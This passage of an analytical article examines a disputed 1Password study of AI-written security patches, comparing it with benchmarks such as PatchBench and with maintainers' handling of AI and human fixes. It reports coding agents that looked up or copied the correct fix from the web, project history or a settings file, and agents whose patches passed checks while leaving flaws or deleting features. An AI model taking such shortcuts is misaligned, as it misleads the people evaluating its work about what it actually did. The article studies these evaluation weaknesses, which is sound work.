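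Hussain called the paper "slop" and asked for a correction or a retraction. She was particularly concerned that a well-known company's publicity had drawn attention away from better research by groups with fewer resources. She supports independent tests of AI companies' claims, and for that reason thinks the tests need high standards.

Missing citations don't change how many patches worked, so they aren't evidence that 26 percent is too high or too low. But reading the earlier work might have improved the experiment. For example, the researchers could have checked the AI graders by comparing the patches with verified human fixes, as AutoPatchBench does.

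Davi Ottenheimer went much further on his blog, flyingpenguin, and accused 1Password of disinformation. He used a 2018 European Commission definition, which covers verifiably false or misleading information, spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, that may cause public harm. He argues that the researchers knew about serious grading errors, described them late in the paper, and still put the uncorrected figures in the abstract to promote a commercial research unit. He said he was filing a complaint and urged others to do the same.

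The omission is real, but the researchers disclosed the errors themselves and published the data that let others check them, so an attempt to deceive seems unlikely. The errors made the AI patches look better than they were, so correcting them would have given 1Password a more alarming headline. Ottenheimer's post also includes unrelated grievances against the company.

His stronger point is that the study has no human baseline. The researchers didn't ask developers to patch the same six vulnerabilities under similar conditions, so nobody knows whether people would have done better than 26 percent.

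### The parties' interests

The study was the first project of a new research team at a company that sells security products, and a striking result brings attention to both. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, which introduces the team, promises "Security research with scientific rigor" and advertises the company's products below the study's figures. But SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, quotes Hoodlet as saying that the goal was to give defenders tools and methods for fixing vulnerabilities better. Releasing the data and software fits that goal, and it exposed the team to the criticism that followed.

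Trail of Bits has interests on the other side. It works on Patch the Planet with OpenAI, which made one of the two models in the study, and received early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber through the programme. The August paper criticised some of the firm's AI-written patches. According to Hussain, Trail of Bits was also the most recent former employer of all three researchers.

Hussain disclosed that she used to work at Trail of Bits, and she wrote her criticism after sharing the firm's post. Trail of Bits credits Ottenheimer with raising several of its points about the instructions and grading. The three critiques are therefore not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each critic had examined the study separately.

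## What other patching benchmarks found

Other researchers have tested AI patching on many more than six vulnerabilities, with success rates from 24 to 97 percent. They used different bugs, models and definitions of success, so their rates can't sensibly be averaged or compared directly with the 26 percent of clean fixes in the 1Password study. But some pairs of results share the same model or bugs, which helps show what causes the differences.

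When Meta introduced AutoPatchBench in April 2025, it credited Google with pioneering the use of language models to fix crashes found by fuzzers, and gave Google's fix rate as 15 percent. In 2026, University of Maryland researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on *SEC-bench*, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and it passed 97.3 percent of the tasks.

The Maryland researchers doubted that the problem was nearly solved. The vulnerabilities were public, so the model might have reproduced fixes from its training data. SEC-bench also checks only whether the original sample input still crashes the program. The researchers designed *PatchBench*, published in September, to avoid both problems.

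### Memorised fixes

To estimate how many SEC-bench patches came from memory, the researchers measured how closely each one resembled the developers' own fix:

similarity = 0.3*W* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

*W* measures how much of the two patches' text matches, and *K* does the same with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the structure of the code around the patches, and *D* compares how data moves through it. The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. In a trial on 100 patches that three people had also compared by hand, this threshold gave no false alarms.

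By this measure, agents had memorised 25 percent of their patches on average, compared with 11 percent when the same models received just the vulnerable code and had no tools. The researchers suggest that agents recall more fixes because they see more of the surrounding code. But seeing more code also helps a model work out a fix without recalling it. Many memory errors have one obvious repair, such as adding a missing length check, and two programmers could easily write it the same way. The 25 percent may therefore include patches the model didn't recall, and it excludes any where the model remembered the idea but wrote it differently.

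Another way to test for memorisation is to alter the bugs. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) tested 14 models on 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial versions of them. Each artificial version was repaired code with a small change that brought the flaw back. In one, the safety check remained but was applied to the wrong variable. The models, none newer than the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 generation, had one attempt at each vulnerable function and were given no other code. A patch succeeded if it compiled and passed the tests for that vulnerability.

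Between them, the models fixed only 10 of the 41 altered copies. They did better on the originals, possibly because they had memorized them. However, 23 of the copies come from three vulnerabilities, so a few that are hard to fix could account for much of the difference.

An agent can find a fix in the test environment instead of remembering one. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes three agents that did this. One searched the web and opened the upstream fix with its fourth tool call. Another found an earlier, related repair in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. The third read a settings file that gave the location of the correct patch. The paper also surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets. According to Pogorelec, all five built for AI agents had at least one of the nine weaknesses Le and colleagues looked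 for.

The security company Endor Labs had similar trouble with its own benchmark. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that leaked files and remembered patches had inflated some of its scores.

The vulnerabilities in *PatchBench* are older than those in the 1Password study, so the Maryland researchers disguised them. For each project, they undid the historical fix in the newest version where doing so still brought the flaw back. They then changed the nearby code without affecting what it did, for example by renaming variables and rearranging loops, so that the old fix no longer fitted. The agents also had no web access.

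Fewer than 2 percent of the patches from each of three agents then scored above 0.75. The disguise may have lowered the scores, but the tasks were also harder. About 40 percent of the patches scored zero, which means they changed none of the parts of the program that the correct patch changed.

### Removing the flaw as well as the crash

A program can crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. One of the SEC-bench vulnerabilities is in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. If a function call has 15 or more arguments (input values), the compiler should pack them into a list. The two conditions that determined when to do this were inconsistent, so the compiler sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed.

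The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and could still crash. If the first argument was itself a list, the virtual machine treated it as the full set of arguments and returned a wrong result without an error message.

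PatchBench consists of tasks like this one. After a crash, a memory checker lists the functions that were running at the time. PatchBench includes only vulnerabilities whose fix was in a function not on that list, so an agent can't find the right place just by following the list. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects.

They also examined every historical fix by hand, removed unrelated changes, and dropped the task if the fix didn't address the cause. One supposed fix, in the graphics library Skia, only changed how the program interpreted the sample input, so that input no longer caused a crash.

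To grade the patches, the researchers needed many more inputs than the original proof of concept, so they ran two fuzzers on each vulnerable program for ten minutes each. The first followed the proof of concept's route through the code and then branched off. It typically found 33 more inputs that caused the crash. The second explored the program more broadly and typically found four.

The researchers then ran all the inputs on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the correct patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program became security tests, and inputs that crashed neither became tests of normal behaviour. An AI patch solved the task if it met four conditions:

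- None of the crashing inputs causes a memory error any more.
- None of the harmless inputs causes a new memory error.
- The program's output for each harmless input is the same as with the correct patch.
- The project's own tests still pass, apart from any that fail even with the correct patch.

The third condition is the most unusual, and it can catch silent wrong answers like those in mruby. Without it, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average.

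Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 11 agents, solving 59.2 percent of the tasks. It stopped the sample crash in 97.2 percent of them but all the related crashes in only 81.7 percent. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which the 1Password researchers also used, solved 56.8 percent. Three systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition in automated vulnerability repair, solved between 29.6 and 48.4 percent.

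All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Together they solved the other 146, only 20 more than Codex solved alone. A team that ran all 11 and picked a correct patch whenever there was one would still have failed on nearly a third of the vulnerabilities. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate to only 61.5 percent.

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the sample crash but failed another condition. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near the crash that other inputs could get around. Other agents wrote patches that damaged the programs. In Assimp, which imports 3D models, Claude Code prevented a memory error by rewriting a loop, but the imported models then had the wrong number of faces. Buttercup, which Trail of Bits built for the competition, patched the network analysis library nDPI by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted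 connections.

The grading was slightly too lenient. The researchers reviewed the patches that had passed and found that 7.1 percent of Codex's left part of the cause in place. Counting those as failures would reduce its score to about 55 percent. They found no sign that the grading was also too strict, since all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison were wrong. A bigger limitation is that every task involves a crash in a C or C++ program, so the results are a poor guide to flaws like the one in Spring AI, where the program runs an attacker's code without crashing.

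### Tests written for the real fix

Maintainers who fix a vulnerability often add a test for it, which researchers can use to grade AI patches. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests from 20 projects. The study ran three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, five times on every vulnerability.

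In 47.1 percent of attempts, the patch met the usual standard: it stopped the proof of concept and passed the project's existing tests. Only 27.1 percent of attempts also passed the maintainers' new tests. Of the 2,952 patches that met the usual standard, 1,250 (42.3 percent) failed the new tests.

One of these patches was for the programming language PHP. The function call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9, even though the second value is text. PHP checked the types of the two values incorrectly, so some combinations made it crash. The AI patch required both values to be text at the point where the crash occurred. This stopped the crash and passed all the old tests, but `range(9.9, '0')` now produced an error. The maintainers' new test makes this call and checks the resulting list.

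Le and colleagues used the same approach on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The two papers share two authors and the PHP example, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

Passing the new tests doesn't guarantee a good patch. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that passed and judged 74 percent to be equivalent to the maintainers' fix. Another 10 percent got around a security or functional check and were wrong. Most of the rest worked but were slower or clumsier than the maintainers' version.

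Maintainers' tests can reject good patches, as can the tests in *CVE-Bench*, the set of 20 Python vulnerabilities behind giovannigatti's post. *PatchEval* (2025) is a benchmark for Go, JavaScript and Python. Its developers found that some of its tests were tied too closely to one way of fixing the flaw. In July 2026 they released PatchEval-Verified, whose revised tests for 230 vulnerabilities are meant to accept any real fix.

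Scores on PatchEval-Verified are much higher than on the other strict benchmarks. The project's page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), reports that Codex fixed 187 of the 230 vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5 (81.3 percent) and 193 with GPT-5.6 Sol (83.9 percent). Codex with GPT-5.5 is also one of the two combinations in the 1Password study, so its score here is the best evidence that the study's failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary vulnerabilities. But the original benchmark dates from November 2025, and the models may have reproduced some of the fixes from their training data.

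### Which vulnerabilities are hardest

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested a simpler way of using AI. A Gemini Flash model wrote five patches for each of 64 Java vulnerabilities. (The paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in another.) The model was given the vulnerable code and the type of flaw, but it couldn't see the rest of the project or run anything. To count as fully correct, a patch had to compile, stop the exploit and pass all the project's tests.

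Of 319 patches, 79 (24.8 percent) met all these conditions. That is close to 1Password's 26 percent only by coincidence, since the models, bugs and working conditions were all different. Just over half of the patches failed both the security test and the functional tests. The functional failures were less serious than that may sound, because a single failed test was enough, and at least half of all the patches passed at least 99.9 percent as many tests as the human fix did.

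Al-Maamari's results are more useful for comparing types of flaw. The model fixed endless loops 45 percent of the time, but none of its 40 patches for faulty input validation worked, though these covered only eight vulnerabilities, with five patches each. The model also tended to do worse where the human fix was longer. The rank correlation between the length of the human fix and the quality of the AI patches was −0.33, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This is modest evidence that complicated fixes are harder for AI, which the 1Password study couldn't test.

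Results also depended heavily on the vulnerability in the study by Yu and colleagues, which tested up to 30 patches for each one. For 28 percent of the vulnerabilities, some patches passed the old tests but none passed the new ones. For another 31 percent, every patch that passed the old tests passed the new ones. The wide spread of clean-fix rates in the 1Password study therefore wasn't unusual.

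### Progress between model generations

The best evidence of progress comes from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team, which had built one of the AIxCC systems, ran ten combinations of coding agent and model on 63 crashes from the competition's final. Experts had written the flaws behind them into 24 C and Java projects for the competition, so there were no historical fixes for the models to have memorized. Each agent had up to three attempts and saw the error messages from the failed ones. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

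In an earlier test with the same 63 crashes, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 33 correctly. The best combination in February 2026 fixed about 45, and the weakest about 36.

Most of this progress shows up only in the manual review. In the earlier test, 33 patches were correct, which was about 62 percent of those that passed the automatic checks, so about 53 had passed (33 ÷ 0.62). For the best combination in 2026, 45 were correct, or about 80 percent of those that passed, so about 56 had passed (45 ÷ 0.80). The number of patches that passed the automatic checks therefore rose by about three, while the number of correct patches rose by 12.

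The ten combinations still produced 145 patches that passed the automatic checks but were wrong. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, which 55 patches did, while 38 treated a symptom instead of the cause. In a variant of a well-known flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted the kinds of remote lookup an attacker could trigger, but the correct fix was to turn the lookups off. The agents in the 1Password study did something similar in Spring AI, where they filtered the input to a dangerous component but left the component in place.

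Le and colleagues compared three Claude models on their 112 bugs:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

The improvement on the maintainers' tests was 17 points, compared with 12.5 for stopping the crash. The paper calls the improvement on the maintainers' tests marginal, but its own figures don't support that. *PatchBench* shows a gain of similar size between two OpenAI models. The OpenHands agent solved 42.3 percent of the tasks with GPT-5 and 58.2 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

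There is much less evidence about models released since August 2026. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), updated on 5 November, includes several of them, but its overall score combines 56 patching tasks with 60 tasks in which the model must find an input that crashes a program. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0 percent overall and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 76.3 percent, a difference of about two tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4 percent with its normal restrictions and 74.6 percent with the looser restrictions for verified security users. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so refusals probably explain much of that gap. They may also explain why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1 percent.

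Endor Labs has tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on programming tasks from real Python projects. Each task involved code that had once been part of a security fix. The agents were told to follow good security practice but weren't told about the flaw, so this wasn't a test of patching in the usual sense. According to Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 87.2 percent of the tasks, and for 37.4 percent of the tasks the code was also secure. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 82.1 and 34.1 percent. Both models beat their predecessors.

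None of these benchmarks includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the only one with a result for Opus 5.5 is CyberBench.

### Why the results differ

The table leaves out CyberBench's combined scores and Endor Labs' results, since neither is a success rate for patching known vulnerabilities.

| Test | Bugs | Models | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mierczuk and colleagues | 6 recent, complex vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | AI graders find every known exploit path closed and no wrong change in behaviour | 26.0% |
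| *PatchBench* | 213 disguised C and C++ crashes | 11 agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | No related crashes, and same behaviour as the correct patch | 29.6–59.2% |
| *SEC-bench* | 300 public C and C++ vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sample crash stops | 97.3% |
| Le and colleagues | 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust | Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7 | Passes the maintainers' new tests | 43.8–60.7% |
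| Yu and colleagues | 209 vulnerabilities in 20 projects | GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4 | Passes the old tests and the maintainers' new ones | 27.1% |
| PatchEval-Verified | 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Passes revised tests that should accept any real fix | 81.3%, 83.9% |
| Team Atlanta | 63 flaws written for a competition, in C and Java | 10 combinations from early 2026 | Human reviewers judge the patch correct | About 57–71% |
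| Al-Maamari | 64 Java vulnerabilities | Gemini Flash, one attempt without tools | Compiles, stops the exploit and passes all tests | 24.8% |
| Garg and Degiovanni | 41 altered copies of Java vulnerabilities | 14 older models | Any model's patch compiles and passes the vulnerability's tests | 24% (10 of 41) |

Scores depend more on the benchmark than on the model generation. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97 percent on SEC-bench, 84 percent on PatchEval-Verified and 59 percent on PatchBench. That 38-point range is about twice the improvement that Team Atlanta found between 2025 and early 2026.

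The gap between SEC-bench and PatchBench scores comes mainly from PatchBench's stricter grading. Codex stopped the sample crash in 97.3 percent of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2 percent of PatchBench tasks, even though the PatchBench bugs are harder. Its score fell only when the researchers applied their other conditions. The harder bugs also contribute to the gap, because a patch near the crash is more likely to fail those conditions when the real mistake is somewhere else.

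Stricter grading rejected a similar share of patches in several of the studies. Among patches that stopped the known crash, 39 percent of those by the best PatchBench agent failed another condition, and in the test by Le and colleagues, 33 percent of Opus 4.7's did. Yu and colleagues' figure was 42 percent, but it covers only patches that had also passed the old tests. In the 1Password study, the graders reported another fault in at least 40 percent of the patches that blocked the exploit under good conditions. The studies used different bugs, so the similar rates may be partly coincidence, but they make it less likely that most of the faults reported by 1Password's AI graders were false.

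The information an agent receives can also change its score. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4 how to build and test the software, it stopped the crash for 92 percent of the 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 72 percent. Its patches passed the maintainers' tests for 36 percent of the bugs, up from 28 percent, a gain of only two bugs. In Go, a readable proof of concept raised the crash-stopping rate by 26 points and the test-passing rate by 6.5 points. Such help mainly makes it easier for an agent to stop the crash, so it inflates scores most on benchmarks that check only whether the crash stops.

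The agent software matters too. Team Atlanta found that it made less difference than the model, but all four agents it tested were general-purpose. In PatchBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2 percent of the tasks in Codex, 42.7 percent in Buttercup and 29.6 percent in RoboDuck, another system from the competition. Among other design choices, RoboDuck let the model end a run when its confidence was too low to continue.

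Differences between models can't explain why the 1Password result is so low, since GPT-5.5 in Codex fixed 81 percent of the vulnerabilities in PatchEval-Verified. The misleading prompts and the ban on running code in one mode account for some of the 55-point gap, but they lowered the average by at most 22 points, according to the estimates in the previous section. The rest must come mainly from the harder vulnerabilities and the stricter grading. Separating those two causes would require grading patches for simple and complicated vulnerabilities by the same standard.

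## What happened to AI and human patches in real projects

In real projects, maintainers decide whether a patch works, rather than a benchmark's designers setting the criteria in advance, and their decisions often leave a public record. When Trail of Bits criticised the 1Password study on 15 September, it published two sets of figures from its own work. The first shows what maintainers did with the AI-written patches from Patch the Planet, its joint programme with OpenAI. The second shows how often developers at the firm's clients failed to fix a vulnerability at the first attempt.

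Trail of Bits stands to benefit if AI patching looks good. Anyone can look up the public pull requests behind the first set of figures, but the second comes from consulting work and is harder for outsiders to check.

### How maintainers received the AI patches

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers can merge, ask the author to revise, or close. In Patch the Planet, agents wrote the patches while Trail of Bits' engineers directed the work and checked the results. By 14 September the firm had submitted 240 public pull requests. Maintainers hadn't yet decided on 54 of them. The other 186 ended like this:

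| Outcome | Pull requests | Share of the 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, no revision to the security fix observed | 91 | 48.9% |
| Merged after a revision that affected security | 33 | 17.7% |
| Merged, unclear whether anyone revised the security fix | 2 | 1.1% |
| Closed because other work replaced it | 36 | 19.4% |
| Closed for reasons of policy, process, scope or maintenance | 14 | 7.5% |
| Closed as a duplicate of another fix | 3 | 1.6% |
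| Closed on technical grounds | 4 | 2.2% |
| Closed for other or unclear reasons | 3 | 1.6% |

Maintainers therefore merged 126 pull requests, or 67.7 percent. Trail of Bits emphasised that they had accepted the original security fix in 72 percent of those. The share is much lower if it also takes in the pull requests that maintainers closed:

91 ÷ 126 ≈ 72% of merged pull requests

91 ÷ 186 ≈ 49% of decided pull requests

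Neither figure is the share of patches that were correct. Every closed pull request counts as a failure in the 49 percent figure, but maintainers can close a good patch because they have already fixed the problem. During the programme's first week, for example, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged their own fixes for eight reported issues within hours, so even a good AI patch for any of those issues would have arrived too late.

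The 72 percent has the opposite weakness, because maintainers can merge a patch without noticing its flaws. The Linux maintainers did this with their own first fix for Copy Fail. Trail of Bits acknowledges that acceptance doesn't make a patch correct.

Some of the 91 may not have been security fixes. The 64 pull requests in Trail of Bits' account of the first week included an automated security scan for python.org, a clearer confirmation message for administrators of the Python package index, and support for another data format in a cryptography library. The firm wrote that its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes". The September post describes all 91 as security fixes but doesn't explain whether the firm removed this other work before counting. If it didn't, some pull requests needed no security revision because they weren't security fixes.

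The count of four technical rejections probably leaves out some faulty patches. A maintainer who sees a mistake in a patch may find it easier to write a new one than to explain the mistake. The pull request can then be recorded as replaced, not as rejected on technical grounds. The freenginx patch described below had two defects, and the maintainer closed it and committed a separate fix.

The 33 revised patches are more informative. The revisions included repairs to the proposed fix and extensions of what it protected. Counting the four technical rejections, maintainers objected to a patch or changed its security in 37 cases, a fifth of all decided pull requests, after a professional security engineer had already checked it. Some extensions may have gone beyond the reported flaw, so this isn't a failure rate either, but it is a good reason to have someone who knows the project look at the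 patch.

### Bugs that surfaced later

Trail of Bits then looked for problems that the merged patches had caused. It went through about 33,500 later commits in the same projects and investigated those that changed a file modified by a Patch the Planet patch, to see whether they were fixing a problem caused by that patch. An agent tried to demonstrate each suspected regression with a proof of concept, and other agents and the firm's engineers then challenged the findings.

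The search found at least ten functional bugs, four bugs in the projects' build, test or release automation, and one performance bug, but no exploitable vulnerabilities.

Two of the examples come from cryptography libraries. The first patch stopped go-jose, which handles signed and encrypted messages, from crashing when a message lacked a header. But it also exposed an existing gap in the library's checks, so messages could now be decrypted even if their key was the wrong length for the encryption method they declared. A later change added the missing check. The Copy Fail repair similarly exposed an old mistake in the surrounding code.

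The second patch was for Noble's version of FROST, a protocol that lets several parties produce a signature together in rounds. When a party retried the second round, the patched code returned a saved result without checking that the retry contained the same authenticated record of the exchange, so changed or outdated data could go undetected. The maintainer fixed this by making the code compare each retry with the original record.

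Both bugs involve a missing security check, so the patches affected security even though Trail of Bits found "no exploitable vulnerabilities." Trail of Bits required evidence of an actual attack to call something a vulnerability, while the graders in the 1Password study only had to judge that a patch had added a vulnerability. Because the Trail of Bits test was stricter, its count of zero can't be compared with the study's 4.5 percent, or with the roughly 8 percent after correction for the Linux errors.

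The method also finds a bug only if someone had already repaired it and the repair touched a file that the patch had changed. Patch the Planet became public on 22 June, so even its earliest patches had been in use for only about three months.

Records of human fixes suggest that three months is long enough for many such bugs to appear. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examines vulnerabilities with more than one patch listed in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It gives the timing for 97 cases in which a fix introduced a bug, and in 91 of these the last patch came within 30 days of the first. But bugs that take years to find often get a separate NVD entry, which would keep them out of this count. The three-month follow-up is therefore decent evidence that the patches didn't cause widespread, obvious breakage, but weaker evidence that they contain no hidden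 vulnerabilities.

Fifteen bugs would be about one for every eight merged pull requests. This ratio is rough because one pull request can cause several bugs and Trail of Bits is still extending the search to all the patches it wrote.

### Other AI patches in use

Patch the Planet had security engineers involved in every patch, which most AI-written changes don't. Two studies of GitHub cover a broader range of AI-written changes. Both draw on the same 33,596 pull requests, which coding agents such as Codex, Copilot and Claude Code submitted to well-known projects between late 2024 and summer 2025. The models were therefore much older than those in the 1Password study.

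Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 of these pull requests as related to security. Maintainers merged 61.5 percent of the ones they had decided on, compared with 77.3 percent of the agents' other pull requests. For the 506 that fixed vulnerabilities, the share was 53.9 percent. (It matches 1Password's 53.9 percent by pure coincidence. This is a share that maintainers accepted, and 1Password's is a share that failed.)

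Differences in how people use the agents affect these rates. Maintainers merged 86.6 percent of Codex's security-related pull requests and 49.6 percent of Copilot's, but the two agents were doing different work. Four-fifths of Copilot's pull requests responded to a problem that someone had already filed with the project, compared with only 2 percent of Codex's.

Review times are another reason not to equate merging with correctness. Half of the merged pull requests unrelated to security were accepted within seven minutes, which leaves little time for review. The median for security-related ones was almost four hours.

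*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) filtered the collection differently and found 675 security-related pull requests. Maintainers had merged 354 and closed 219 without merging, a merge rate of 61.8 percent among decided requests, almost the same as in the other study.

They also scanned each project's code before and after the change with Semgrep, a tool that searches for patterns associated with security flaws. The scan raised at least one new alert for 104 of the 675 pull requests, or 15.4 percent, and maintainers merged many of the flagged pull requests. More than a third of the alerts concerned text-matching rules that can become extremely slow on certain inputs. The true share with new vulnerabilities may be lower, because a person would have to confirm each alert, or higher, because a pattern search would easily miss something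 like the off-by-one error in Linux.

Google has released less information about CodeMender, Google DeepMind's patching agent. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind's CodeMender Becomes AI Co-Developer for Open Source Security Fixes* (2025), open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months. Google DeepMind (2025) said that researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Neither account includes the number of patches that projects rejected or researchers discarded before submission, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

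CodeMender has worked on a larger scale since 29 July 2026, when OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software, became able to attach CodeMender's patches to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the system withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. For other projects, the system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests.

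These checks are close to the usual benchmark standard. Yu and colleagues found that 42 percent of the patches accepted under that standard failed the maintainers' new tests. CodeMender may do better, but the announcement has no figures on acceptance or correctness. Google's engineers also review each patch by hand, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure for the beta phase. This review may be the step that catches most of the incorrect patches that pass the tests.

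Comments from maintainers are scarce. Trail of Bits has published several about Patch the Planet, all favourable and chosen by the firm. One maintainer was pleased to have "hundreds of actionable bug reports, many with proposed fixes". Another wrote that the reports were better than any others the project had received that year. Most of the praise is for the reports and the people who worked on them, so it is weak evidence that the patches were correct.

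### How often people's first fixes fail

When Trail of Bits finds vulnerabilities in a client's software, it sends the client a detailed report, and the client's developers write the fixes. The firm then checks whether each fix resolves the problem. It keeps the first attempt on record even if the developers later replace it.

The firm examined the first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities from 236 assessments between 2024 and 2026. Of those fixes, 283 (12.5 percent) did not fully resolve the reported flaw. The 95 percent confidence interval is 10.5 to 14.5 percent.

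That interval accounts for how fixes from the same assessment tend to be similar, since the same developers usually wrote them. If all the fixes had been independent, the interval would have been about 11.1 to 13.9 percent. The 2,265 fixes are therefore about as informative as 1,050 independent ones.

The developers worked in favourable conditions. They maintained the software themselves, had an explanation of each flaw from professionals, and knew that the same professionals would examine their patches. A volunteer who gets a vague report about code that someone else wrote years ago would probably do worse.

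The true failure rate was probably above 12.5 percent even for these developers. Trail of Bits' engineers sometimes pointed out a mistake in conversation, and the client corrected it before the formal review, so the failed attempt may never have entered the records. The firm also left out cases where the records didn't show whether the fix had worked. And the 12.5 percent covers only fixes that failed to resolve the reported flaw, so the 283 may not include fixes that resolved it but broke a feature or opened a new vulnerability elsewhere.

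It is tempting to put this next to the 53.9 percent of AI patches that failed in the 1Password study and conclude that AI is four times as likely to get a fix wrong. Almost everything else differed as well:

| | Client developers | 1Password study |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 2,265 from 236 assessments | 6 chosen for their complicated fixes |
| Who wrote the patch | People who maintained the software | Agents new to the code |
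| Information | A detailed report from the firm that found the flaw | Prompts of mixed quality, two of the nine with a wrong fix |
| Testing | Developers' normal tools | No building or running code in one of three modes |
| Who judged the patch | Security engineers | The two AI models |
| What counts as failure | Reported flaw not fully resolved | Flaw left open, new vulnerability added, or both |

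The last difference is the easiest to correct for. The study's closest equivalent to the human figure is the 51.5 percent of patches that left the original vulnerability open, and using it barely changes the gap. The published data don't allow a similar correction for the other differences, and the choice of vulnerabilities alone could account for much of the gap.

Trail of Bits also doesn't report how many of the client developers used AI to write their fixes. By 2026 some of them probably did, so the 12.5 percent rate may not reflect human-written fixes alone.

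The firm's two records are more comparable, since people judged the patches in both. Maintainers made security-related revisions to 33 (27 percent) of the 124 merged Patch the Planet pull requests with a clear history, about twice the clients' failure rate. But some of those revisions extended a fix that already worked, and one pull request can contain several patches, which gives maintainers more to revise. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that AI patches are worse, but the Patch the Planet figures are no evidence that they are better.

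Public records give a much lower figure for human mistakes. Qi and colleagues found 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the NVD as of May 2025. For 1,646 of them, the database listed several patches. Three security researchers read all of these records and found 641 with an incomplete fix and 119 with a fix that introduced a bug. Even if no record belongs to both groups, that is only

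(641 + 119) ÷ 25,113 ≈ 3.0%

of all the vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits checked every fix it counted, but nobody does that for the whole NVD. A faulty fix enters the 3 percent only if someone noticed the fault and the later patch went into the same entry. The incomplete repairs to Spring AI's other database translators, for instance, led to a new CVE number. The 3 percent is therefore a minimum.

The mistakes look familiar. One developer tried to fix a flaw in the Linux file system XFS by rejecting any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could become negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later. In another Linux fix, the developer assumed a function always returned zero when it succeeded. It could also return a positive number on success, so the new check rejected most valid names for network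 devices.

Qi and colleagues found that in almost every case where the first patch introduced a new vulnerability, a founder, core developer or early contributor to the project had committed the patch, so inexperience wasn't the reason.

### One bug, two faulty fixes

An agent and a person independently tried to fix the same vulnerability in freenginx, a web server derived from the widely used nginx, and both got it wrong. Mierczuk and colleagues examined this in their paper's case study.

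Freenginx has a module that lets website operators handle requests with Perl code. That code can give freenginx a callback to run later. Trail of Bits explains that Perl could destroy the callback before freenginx used it, so the server might try to run a callback that no longer existed. Three paths through the code led to this error.

An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that covered only two of the three paths. The maintainer closed the pull request and committed a separate fix that covered all three.

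Both fixes kept the callback alive until freenginx had finished with it. This is a sensible repair, but it created a new problem when a request ended early:

1. A visitor's request sets up a callback.
2. The request times out before the callback runs.
3. Freenginx begins to clean up and makes the request unusable.
4. It then releases the callback that the fix had kept alive.
5. Releasing the callback can run more Perl code, which tries to use the request and crashes the worker, the process that was serving the visitor.

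According to flyingpenguin, a visitor could trigger the crash in the maintainer's version. If that counts as a vulnerability, the maintainer's fix belongs in the study's S4 category, because it closed the old flaw but added a new one. The agent's patch belongs in S5, because it also left part of the old flaw open. Both would count as failures in the 53.9 percent, though the maintainer's fix was clearly better.

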